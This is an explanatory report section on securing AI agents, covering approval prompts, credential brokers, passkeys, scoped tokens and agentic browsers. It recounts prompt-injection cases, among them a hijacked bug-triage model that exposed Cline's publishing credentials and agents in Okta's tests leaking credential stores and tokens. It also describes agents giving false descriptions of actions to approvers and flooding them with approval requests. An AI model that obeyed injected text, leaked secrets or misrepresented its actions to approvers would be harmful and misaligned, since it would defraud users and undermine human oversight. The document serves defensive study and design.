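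A separate attack in April targeted LiteLLM servers directly. The security company Sysdig reported that attackers began exploiting a database flaw within about two days of its disclosure and targeted the tables that hold provider keys. This shows the risk of the hub more clearly than the March attack, in which the malware collected any secrets it could find.

### Has a deceived model caused harm outside tests?

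At least one real attack appears to have started with a deceived model. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, a coding agent, that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline's developers had been using a model to sort bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan had found that an instruction in a report's title could hijack that model and expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Khan, another person found his test and used the method against Cline.

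The extra software was mostly harmless, and about 4,000 people downloaded the release before Cline withdrew it. The case shows that prompt injection can lead to a real compromise, but it did far less known damage than the Bybit or Binance theft. Most other evidence of deceived models comes from experiments and vendors' demonstrations, such as those by Varonis and LayerX.

One explanation is that attackers still have easier methods. A stolen token works every time until someone revokes it, while a message to a model may fail. Agents also have less authority over large sums than the people and services in the two cryptocurrency thefts. If companies give agents more authority, deceiving them will become more profitable.

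Another explanation is that these attacks are harder to detect. A cryptocurrency theft appears on a public blockchain, and the use of a stolen Drift token left records of unusual exports. When a manipulated agent sends a file or pays an invoice, the records may show only an authorized program doing an ordinary job. The user may not notice either, as the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues showed. Public incidents are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often models are deceived.

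Investigators would need the text the model received as well as a record of its actions. For instance, an action log could show that Binance's AI tool had connected to Engineer A's computer, but not whether the tool was following a direct command or an instruction hidden in something it had read. Companies can preserve that evidence by logging agents' full inputs where the agents can't alter them. Such a log would contain private data and perhaps passwords, so it would need as much protection as the systems it records.

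## Does an approval prompt show what will be executed?

An approval prompt often shows only the agent's description of an action, and an attacker who controls the agent can make that description false. In the invoice job, the employee might read that the agent wants to pay the supplier and click "Approve", while the actual payment order sends the money to a thief. The bank's records would show a properly approved payment.

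An approval prompt is meant to let a person stop a harmful action before it happens. That works only if the person learns what the action is from something other than the agent. Even an agent that no attacker controls can describe an action wrongly, for instance after a fake screen has deceived it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test: a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that executes. Researchers have found shipping products in which the executed action differed from the approved one.

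### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures have the same problem. A signature proves that someone's key signed a particular file, but the signer relies on a computer to display the file, and malware can make it display something else. The signer may then be held to something they never agreed to, as Josang and Alfayyadh note in *Robust WYSIWYS*. The requirement that the display match the signed content is called "what you see is what you sign". According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, two of the company's leaders, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase in 1998.

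"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is not literally true. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits of a file, only one of the possible ways to display them. Some program has to translate the bits, and the signer has to trust that program.

A hardware wallet moves that program to a separate device. The device holds the keys to the owner's cryptocurrency and has its own screen, so an infected computer can't change what the owner reads before signing. But if the wallet can't decode the transaction, the owner is asked to approve a screen of unreadable data, which the wallet maker Ledger calls blind signing in its *Clear Signing overview*. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, lists the Bybit theft among the losses that blind signing contributed to, and announces a shared format for describing Ethereum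 transactions in plain language. Independent reviewers check the descriptions, and each wallet's maker chooses which sources to trust.

The wallet's screen and buttons are an example of a trusted path, a channel that untrusted software can't imitate. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *trusted path* as a channel that only the user or the system's security functions can activate.

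European payment law has a similar rule, called dynamic linking, in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, so a thief who changes the payee can't reuse it.

### Four conditions for an agent's approval

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapts these ideas to agents under the name Consent Integrity. The design places a mediator, a trusted program outside the agent, between the agent and anything it can affect. When the agent requests an action A, the mediator produces a description R(A) for the user. Consent Integrity has four conditions:

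| Condition | Requirement | In the invoice job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful rendering | The mediator computes R(A) from A itself, not from the agent's description | The prompt takes the account number from the order that will go to the bank |
| Faithfulness | R(A) includes every fact about A that matters for security | The prompt shows the account number as well as the supplier's name and the amount |
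| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it | The employee reads and answers the prompt on a phone that the agent can't reach |
| Binding | No other action A′ ≠ A executes under the approval of R(A) | If the account number changes after the click, the mediator refuses the order |

An approval can fail on any one of these. A prompt that omits the account number isn't faithful, even if everything on it is correct. If the prompt appears in the agent's own chat window, the agent may be able to enter the employee's "yes" itself. To bind the approval to the order, the mediator stores a hash of the approved order and refuses any order with a different hash.

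Meeting all four conditions doesn't make the payment legitimate. If a forged invoice contains the thief's account number, the prompt will show that number accurately, and the employee will need some other record to compare it with.

### Why commands are harder to display than payments

An approval prompt can display a command exactly and still show the user very little of what will be executed. A bank transfer has a few fields that most people understand, but an equally short command can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

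Weng's mediator therefore tries to determine what a command will do. It decodes disguised text, reads the scripts that the command would run and tracks which files came from the internet. It can't read some programs, such as compiled ones. When it can't classify an action, it marks the action as "uninspectable" and prompts the user. This prompt is uninformative, but it is safer than a false assurance that the action is harmless. The goal is to prevent silent bypasses, which are dangerous actions that run without the mediator showing the danger or flagging the action.

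Weng's prototype implements the analysis, the descriptions and the binding in about 500 lines of code. Weng assumes a trusted path and a mechanism that forces the agent's actions through the mediator, but the prototype includes neither. Without them, an agent could answer its own prompts or bypass the mediator, so the results measure only how well the prototype classifies commands.

Weng tested the prototype on GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It let 133 of 1,330 commands (10.0%) pass without a prompt and flagged the rest. All 133 used programs on its trust list, which may run without a prompt if the mediator finds nothing dangerous. Of these commands, 85 wrote to temporary directories that the prototype treated as harmless. An earlier version had let through 15.0% of the same catalogue, so the 10.0% figure may make the prototype look somewhat better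 than it is.

The prototype also analysed 28,798 examples of normal use from another public catalogue, tldr-pages. It marked 87.0% of them, about 25,054 commands, as uninspectable. It marked about 24,000 of these only because the program wasn't on the trust list.

The prototype would have prompted the user for 95.9% of the normal commands and 90.0% of the abuses, including the commands in which it found a specific danger. A prompt alone is therefore no evidence that something is wrong. A specific warning is better evidence, since the prototype gave one for 30.5% of the abuses and 8.9% of the normal commands.

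Adding programs to the trust list reduces the number of prompts but lets more abuses through, and removing programs does the opposite. Weng concludes that a mediator would have to observe what programs do while they run to avoid this trade-off, because inspecting commands beforehand isn't enough. The rate in daily use may be lower than 87.0%, though, because the catalogue counts each example once, while developers run the same few programs repeatedly.

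### The Verifiable Action Card

A web form is easier to describe than a command because it usually has labelled fields for things like the recipient and the amount. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built an approval system for browser agents that reads those fields. It works as follows:

1. The software marks everything from a web page as untrusted, which separates it from the user's instruction.
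2. When the agent is about to submit something, the software reads the destination site, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself. It doesn't rely on the button's label or the model's summary.
3. It compares these details with the user's instruction. It marks the action as elevated risk if an outside recipient or an amount doesn't appear there, or if the user asked only for information.
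4. A card with the details appears in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter. The default answer is "Deny".
5. As the form goes out, the software compares its recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the action if either has changed.

The design trusts the user's instruction, the software that operates the browser, the form's contents as that software reads them, and the browser's own interface. It doesn't trust the page or anything the model writes. It also assumes the computer is free of malware, whereas a hardware wallet is meant to work even with an infected computer.

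In one test, the user asked to save a transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button would send 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary approval prompt repeated the button's label, while the card showed that the action was a transfer, along with the recipient and the amount.

Irshad and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. They ran 293 trials with five models:

| Approval method | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
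| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card without the marking of page content | 0% | 77% |

A simple program, rather than a person, played the user and refused every card marked as elevated risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software recognised the attacks that reached the approval step, but not that a person would have refused them. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the card and the ordinary prompt to truthful information, but only the card gave the simulated user a risk warning to act on. The sample was also small. If the trials were evenly divided, about 40 were attacks against the full card, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

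The invoice job would be difficult for this system. The employee never typed the account number or the amount, so the card would mark the payment as elevated risk whether the invoice was genuine or forged, and the simulated user would refuse it either way. The study found no wrongly blocked tasks, but in its ordinary tasks the user had typically named the recipient and amount, or the form was a routine one on the same site.

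### Does a truthful prompt change the decision?

A truthful prompt helps only if the person relies on it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting a different action. When the prompt contained only the agent's description, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. When the prompt instead showed a card based on the real action, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against a simulated approver that compared every detail with the task. The card also included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and the attack still succeeded 54% of the time against an approver that believed the explanation. Removing the box reduced that rate to 5%.

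In the same study, Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers, since some products now let a model approve actions. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mainly because the messages contained placeholder text. The agent's explanation made almost no difference to the models. The study had no human participants, so it isn't clear whether people would behave more like the models or like the simulated approver that believed the agent.

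*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with people. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to include the individual invoice rows in the file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The prompt can show the correct file and recipient without revealing that the file contains the invoice rows, which were added several steps earlier.

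The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
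| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact details still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests, so an accurate description of a single action isn't enough when the harm depends on earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. People also spent about twice as long on the better prompts as on the short description. Real users see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, and may be less willing to spend half a minute on each prompt.

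People also make mistakes when the information they see is complete and relevant. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which users received the details of bank transfers by text message before confirming them. When half the digits in the account number had changed, 21% of users failed to notice, and when one of the eight digits had changed, the attack succeeded in 61% of transactions. Software that compared the number with a saved one would have caught every change.

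### Approval fatigue

People who receive many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned a more direct test, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't risking their own files, and people may be more careful when they are, but they would have to be much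 more careful for prompts to be a reliable defence.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. Approving a cryptocurrency signing request can move money irreversibly, yet *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) notes that many users also click through these requests routinely.

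Repeated approval is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. But people who approve actions automatically may still be paying attention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often.

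An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by having the agent send many approval requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this succeeded every time when the number of requests was unlimited, and 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited. These rates don't measure fatigue itself, because the simulated approver didn't tire. It overlooked each kind of discrepancy with a probability that the researchers had to assume. None of the seven agent systems they could test for flooding limited the number of requests within a run.

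### Would fewer, better prompts help?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that reduce the number of prompts by asking the user to approve a whole plan, or by asking only when an action would leave a sandbox. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to give plans more thought. But they may often reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they noticed a danger. Approving a plan also doesn't protect against false data in it, such as a thief's account number.

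In Anthropic's experiment, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, and about 95% did later. This suggests that fewer prompts would help somewhat but wouldn't be enough, since most testers approved the command even early on. The study by Hossain and colleagues suggests that better information can help more, at least when people are willing to read it. Neither study tested fewer and clearer prompts together in people's ordinary work.

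Software can also make many of the approval decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that checks each action blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a manipulated agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. In the tests described there, the model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

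Hossain and colleagues recommend that software decide the cases it can and send the uncertain ones to a person. Their monitor tracks where each file's contents came from. Without any human decisions, it reduced the number of harmful actions one agent carried out in 120 malicious runs from 52 to 6.

In the invoice job, a list of approved payees would also reduce the number of prompts. Payments to listed accounts could go through automatically within a set limit, and the employee would see a prompt only when the supplier's details had changed or the amount was unusual. With so few prompts, the company could reasonably require more than a click to approve each one, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file.

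## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

An agent can use a credential without holding it if separate software adds the credential after the model has chosen an action. The model can't reveal a password that never enters its context, the text it works from. But the agent can still misuse the account. In the invoice job, it could order a payment to a thief's account without seeing the bank key.

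### What a model can do with a secret it can read

A model can copy anything in its context into any form, email or tool call it writes. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this at Okta with an OpenClaw agent and a mock website for a pie business, where an enquiry form asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent's standing instructions mentioned a credential management tool, but its task was only to complete the form. It filled the email field with its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and access tokens for GitHub.

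The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training, and Kirk and Daly give no failure rate. Okta also sells identity products for agents. The test shows that such a leak can happen without an attacker, but provides little evidence of how often stronger models would do the same.

Stronger models were more careful in Okta's other tests, but not reliably. In one, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account through which a user controlled an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the agent to retrieve a login token but not to show it in the chat, because that would be a security risk. The agent agreed and displayed a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens, in a window on the user's computer. The researchers then reset the agent, erasing its memory of the token, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop.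 The agent sent the screenshot, with the token in it, to the chat.

### Adding the secret after the model has decided

A credential broker is a program that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. With a broker, the payment would work as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call with the payee, the amount and the name of the credential to use, but not the credential itself.
2. The agent's software passes the call to the broker.
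3. The broker checks that this agent may use this credential with this service.
4. It attaches the bank key and sends the order to the bank.
5. It returns the bank's answer to the model without the key.

The invoice system already does something similar, because its software attaches the bank key after the model writes the order. But the key is safe only if the agent can't access where the software stores it. Kirk and Daly point out that OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read. A broker should therefore run separately from the agent, with its own permissions.

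Leaving the bank key with a broker stops an attacker from getting it by emailing the agent to ask for it. It also keeps the key out of the conversation, where a hostile router could copy it. It doesn't protect against a forged invoice, because the broker attaches the key to a fraudulent order just as it would to a genuine one.

The broker also has to control where each secret can go. The developer's guide *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* explains how Browser Use, the framework in the LoginTrap tests, handles this. The model writes a placeholder, and the software replaces it with the password when it types into the page. If the software did this on every page, an attacker could get the password by tricking the model into writing the placeholder in a form on a malicious site, so developers can tie each placeholder to particular domains. They also need to stop sending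 screenshots to the model, since a screenshot of the completed form could reveal the password.

In March 2026, the password manager Bitwarden published a tool that delivers one approved credential at a time to a program on the user's machine. It works outside browsers too, but the receiving program must keep the credential away from the model. Bitwarden describes the tool as an early alpha that isn't ready for production.

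*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the broker into the operating system. A gateway holds keys, tokens and session cookies, and the agent can request only the operations declared for its task, such as sending a message. The design is meant to protect the credentials even if an attacker controls the agent's entire process. It works only if the gateway stays isolated from the agent and the rules for what each task may do are written honestly. A broker also keeps many credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed.

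### Filling a password only on the right site

A password manager can act as a broker for websites that offer only a login form. 1Password describes how its integration with Claude, launched in July 2026, signs in:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login, with an optional reason.
2. 1Password's desktop app shows the user the request. It treats everything Claude wrote as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching logins.
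3. The user approves a login for that session, chooses another or refuses.
4. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password's browser extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, then fills in the password and any one-time code and submits the form.
5. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again. Claude learns only whether the login worked.

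Suppose the supplier's email links to a copy of the bank's website. The copy may well deceive the agent, as fake login requests often did in the LoginTrap tests. But the extension won't fill in the password, because the copy's address doesn't match the saved one. The same check would have protected the password that Claude Opus 4.6 submitted to a fake Microsoft page in 1Password's SCAM test. It wouldn't protect private details already in the model's context, which the LoginTrap forms collected.

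The user can undo this protection. When 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, the company's support page advises updating the saved address to match the sign-in page. That is sensible if the bank has moved its login page, but on a fake page it would remove the password's protection. The missing suggestion may be the only sign that something is wrong.

Address matching is also less useful for payment cards, which people use at many shops. In ordinary browsing, the 1Password extension fills card details into frames (pages displayed inside another page) from other sites, because shops often embed another company's payment form. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reported that 1Password planned to add cards to the Claude integration, and that it was an open question whether the integration would withstand the kind of prompt injection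 that had already compromised AI browsers.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private key *k*. To log in, the site sends a random challenge *c*. The browser adds the address *a* of the page the user is really on, and the device returns a signature, which in simplified form is

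σ = Sign<sub>k</sub>(c, a)

The bank accepts the signature only if it covers the challenge the bank sent and the bank's own address. The browser won't offer the bank's passkey on a copy of the bank's site. Even if it did, the signature would cover the copy's address, so the real bank would reject it.

In the invoice job, a passkey would stop the fake bank page even if both the agent and the employee believed the page was real. There is no password for either of them to type, and no saved address for the employee to change by mistake.

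The device normally requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN before it signs, which an agent can't provide. The employee has to be present, so the agent can't log in overnight. 1Password's integration with Claude doesn't support passkeys yet. Some people work around this by logging in themselves and letting the agent continue in the same browser. The passkey then protects only the login and not the session that follows.

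### Tokens with limits

If a service has an interface for programs, the agent can use an access token instead of the user's login. Suppose a token *T* is valid for one service *s*<sub>T</sub>, a set of actions *A*<sub>T</sub>, amounts up to *m*<sub>T</sub> and times before *e*<sub>T</sub>. The service accepts a request *r* only if

service(r) = s<sub>T</sub>, action(r) ∈ A<sub>T</sub>, amount(r) ≤ m<sub>T</sub> and time(r) < e<sub>T</sub>

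The company could give the agent one token for reading email and another for making payments of up to $2,000 within the next ten minutes. A thief who stole the email token couldn't use it at the bank, and the payment token would soon expire. But if the agent tries to pay a forged invoice for $1,900 within those ten minutes, the token allows the payment and the money goes to the forger.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has rules for such tokens. In MCP, the programs that provide the tools are called servers and the agent's software is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, requires the client to name the server for which it wants a token. Each server must reject tokens issued for other servers and may not pass them on. Without these rules, a malicious invoice-reading tool could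 present the agent's token to the bank's server and have it accepted. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance (2026), tying a token to one server depends on support from the authorization server, which issues the tokens.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) also restricts the credentials that identify the client. Since July, it has required clients to use them only with the authorization server that issued them. A malicious tool therefore can't collect them by directing the client to an attacker's authorization server.

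These rules leave two large gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and tools that run as local programs are supposed to get credentials from their environment instead. A company therefore can't tell whether an agent's access is limited just from knowing that the agent uses MCP.

The other gap is that permissions accumulate. The rules advise clients to start with few permissions, called scopes, and request more when a server rejects an action. If the client has already requested the scopes *S* and the rejected action needs *R*, it asks for a new token with *S* ∪ *R* so that the user doesn't have to approve the earlier permissions again. But an agent that begins by reading bank statements and later makes one payment can end up with a token for both. If it then reads a malicious message, the attacker can use both permissions.

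### Collecting secrets outside the agent

Sometimes an MCP server needs a secret from the user, such as a key for another service. Model Context Protocol's *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* proposed opening a web page where the user can enter the secret or approve access directly, so that the secret bypasses both the model and the agent's software. According to the proposal, servers previously had no standard way to collect secrets this way and might ask for the key in an ordinary form inside the agent's software.

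The Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this method, called URL mode, in November 2025. The protocol's July 2026 version forbids servers from using ordinary forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. But Vercel, a web hosting company, finds that support for URL mode varies between clients.

URL mode protects against a compromised client or a model that leaks credentials, but a malicious server could still send the user to a phishing page. The user would have to notice the wrong address, or rely on a password manager or passkey to catch it.

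### What password managers offer in late 2026

Password managers' support for agents is new and incomplete. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) announced 1Password's first version of this support in October 2025, for cloud browsers run by Browserbase. The Claude integration followed in July 2026, only on Macs. On 22 October, 1Password (2026) announced a wider platform for agents, including Meta's Muse, Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots, and Grok Bot.

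Not all of these worked immediately. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) listed Muse and Grok Bot as the first agents and Claude Duet among those expected later. 1Password's product page had a waiting list for agents that weren't ready.

Password manager companies disagree about how closely their products should work with agents. Dashlane supports ordinary autofill in several AI browsers but warns that connecting a password manager directly to an agent creates new risks. Ordinary autofill is also risky because an agent that controls the page might click a suggested login without the user's approval. 1Password removes its suggestions from any tab a compatible agent controls, so the agent has to use the approval process.

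### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. For the invoice, the employee could sign a mandate that names the supplier's account, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The bank would check the payment order against the mandate. If a hostile router or orchestrator changed the account number in the order after the employee signed, the two would no longer match and the bank would refuse the payment.

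The mandate doesn't help if the account number was already false when the employee signed. It also protects little if a manipulated agent can write and sign the mandate itself, so signatures need a trusted path, just as approvals do.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol already defines mandates, but the industry is still working on common standards. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, began work on them, building on Google's protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard lead the alliance's payments group. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no reliable way to confirm who was behind an agent's transaction.

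EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has also published a draft framework for comment. It would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working on the related problem of identifying agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Verifying an agent's identity wouldn't show that the user wanted the payment.

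EMVCo's draft covers card payments, and the Visa, Mastercard and Ant project covers card networks and digital wallets. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would need its bank to support mandates too.

### A logged-in browser needs no password

An agent in a logged-in browser can use the user's accounts without seeing any credential. After a login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with each later request. 1Password acknowledges that its protection ends once the agent has signed in, because what the agent does next depends on the agent's own safeguards.

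Browsers normally protect these sessions with the same-origin policy, which stops one site's pages from reading or changing another's. For example, an advertisement in a frame on a webmail page can't read the user's email. But an agent that can read both pages may carry information from one to the other. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes each website as a separate trust zone and warns of data moving between zones without adequate controls.

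In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They used simple test pages to find out what each agent could read and do.

| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a password shown as dots | Types into a page at the user's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
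| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | Only after permission to switch modes |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four of the seven products could therefore read across sites through frames. Edge couldn't, but its agent read several open tabs from different sites without asking permission. An agent's ability to read masked passwords shows why 1Password makes Claude stop reading the page during a login.

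Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the outer page obtained content from another site's frame, and in the other, a frame obtained content from the page around it. The second version is more realistic, because sensitive sites usually prevent other sites from displaying them in a frame. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused the simple instructions the researchers placed on a page, so the tests show only that an attack against them would be possible if a better prompt injection worked, and the researchers didn't try to develop one.

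OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, while Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study.

The same access could let a malicious page act on another site. In the invoice job, the agent might open a page to check the supplier's details, and that page might get it to submit a payment form at the bank, where the employee is already logged in. The bank would receive a well-formed order through a valid session. A password manager or passkey couldn't prevent this, because the employee's login was genuine.

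A malicious page could also plant false information in the agent's memory. Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined information from pages on different sites when answering later questions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent could remember a false phone number from a fake bank page and later give it to the user as the bank's. If the same happened with a supplier's number, an employee who asked the agent for it to check new bank details could call the thief instead.

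Some products limit the sites their agents can use. Google restricts Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how it identifies them. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks. Users can also give the agent a separate browser profile with only the accounts it needs. This protects the user's other accounts, but the agent can still move information between the accounts in that profile.

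Firefox AI Mode had the fewest risks and the fewest abilities in the study. Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose using separate agents for separate sites, recording where information came from, and letting only people take sensitive actions. They recommend that people avoid agentic browsers until the browsers have better protection. That advice is reasonable for a browser logged in to a company's bank, but stricter than necessary for one with no logged-in accounts.

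### Wrong actions within the permitted limits

A token can limit the kinds of action an agent takes without determining whether a particular action is right. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, says that scopes in MCP define what an agent may do in general but can't settle access to each individual resource. For example, a permission to make payments allows the agent to send money to a thief's account as well as to the supplier's real one.

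Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination, as in the scenario with the outside auditor. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read an internal system, summarise the data and write a report. By doing all three, it passes confidential information to someone who shouldn't have it. Removing the agent's passwords wouldn't help, because the agent uses all its permissions as intended.

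A daily spending cap limits the damage. If the agent can spend at most *C* per day and the company notices fraud within *d* days, the loss can't exceed *C* × *d*. With a cap of $5,000 and a weekly check of the bank's records, a thief could take at most $35,000. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, because the thief can split a large sum into many small payments. The bank or another separate system has to track the total, since an attacker who controls the agent could falsify the agent's own records.

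A list of approved recipients would stop the forged invoice, but only if the agent's token doesn't let it add recipients. Otherwise the attacker will first ask the agent to add one. A protected list still allows errors such as paying an approved supplier twice, but these are usually easier to correct than a payment to a thief. The list offers less protection for email, where an approved recipient may still receive a file meant for someone else.

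Delays can make some actions reversible. If the bank holds each new payment for 24 hours and the company catches and cancels a fraudulent one in that time with probability *q*, the expected loss falls to 1 − *q* times what it would have been. The delay helps only if someone other than the agent receives notice of each payment, checks it, and can cancel it.
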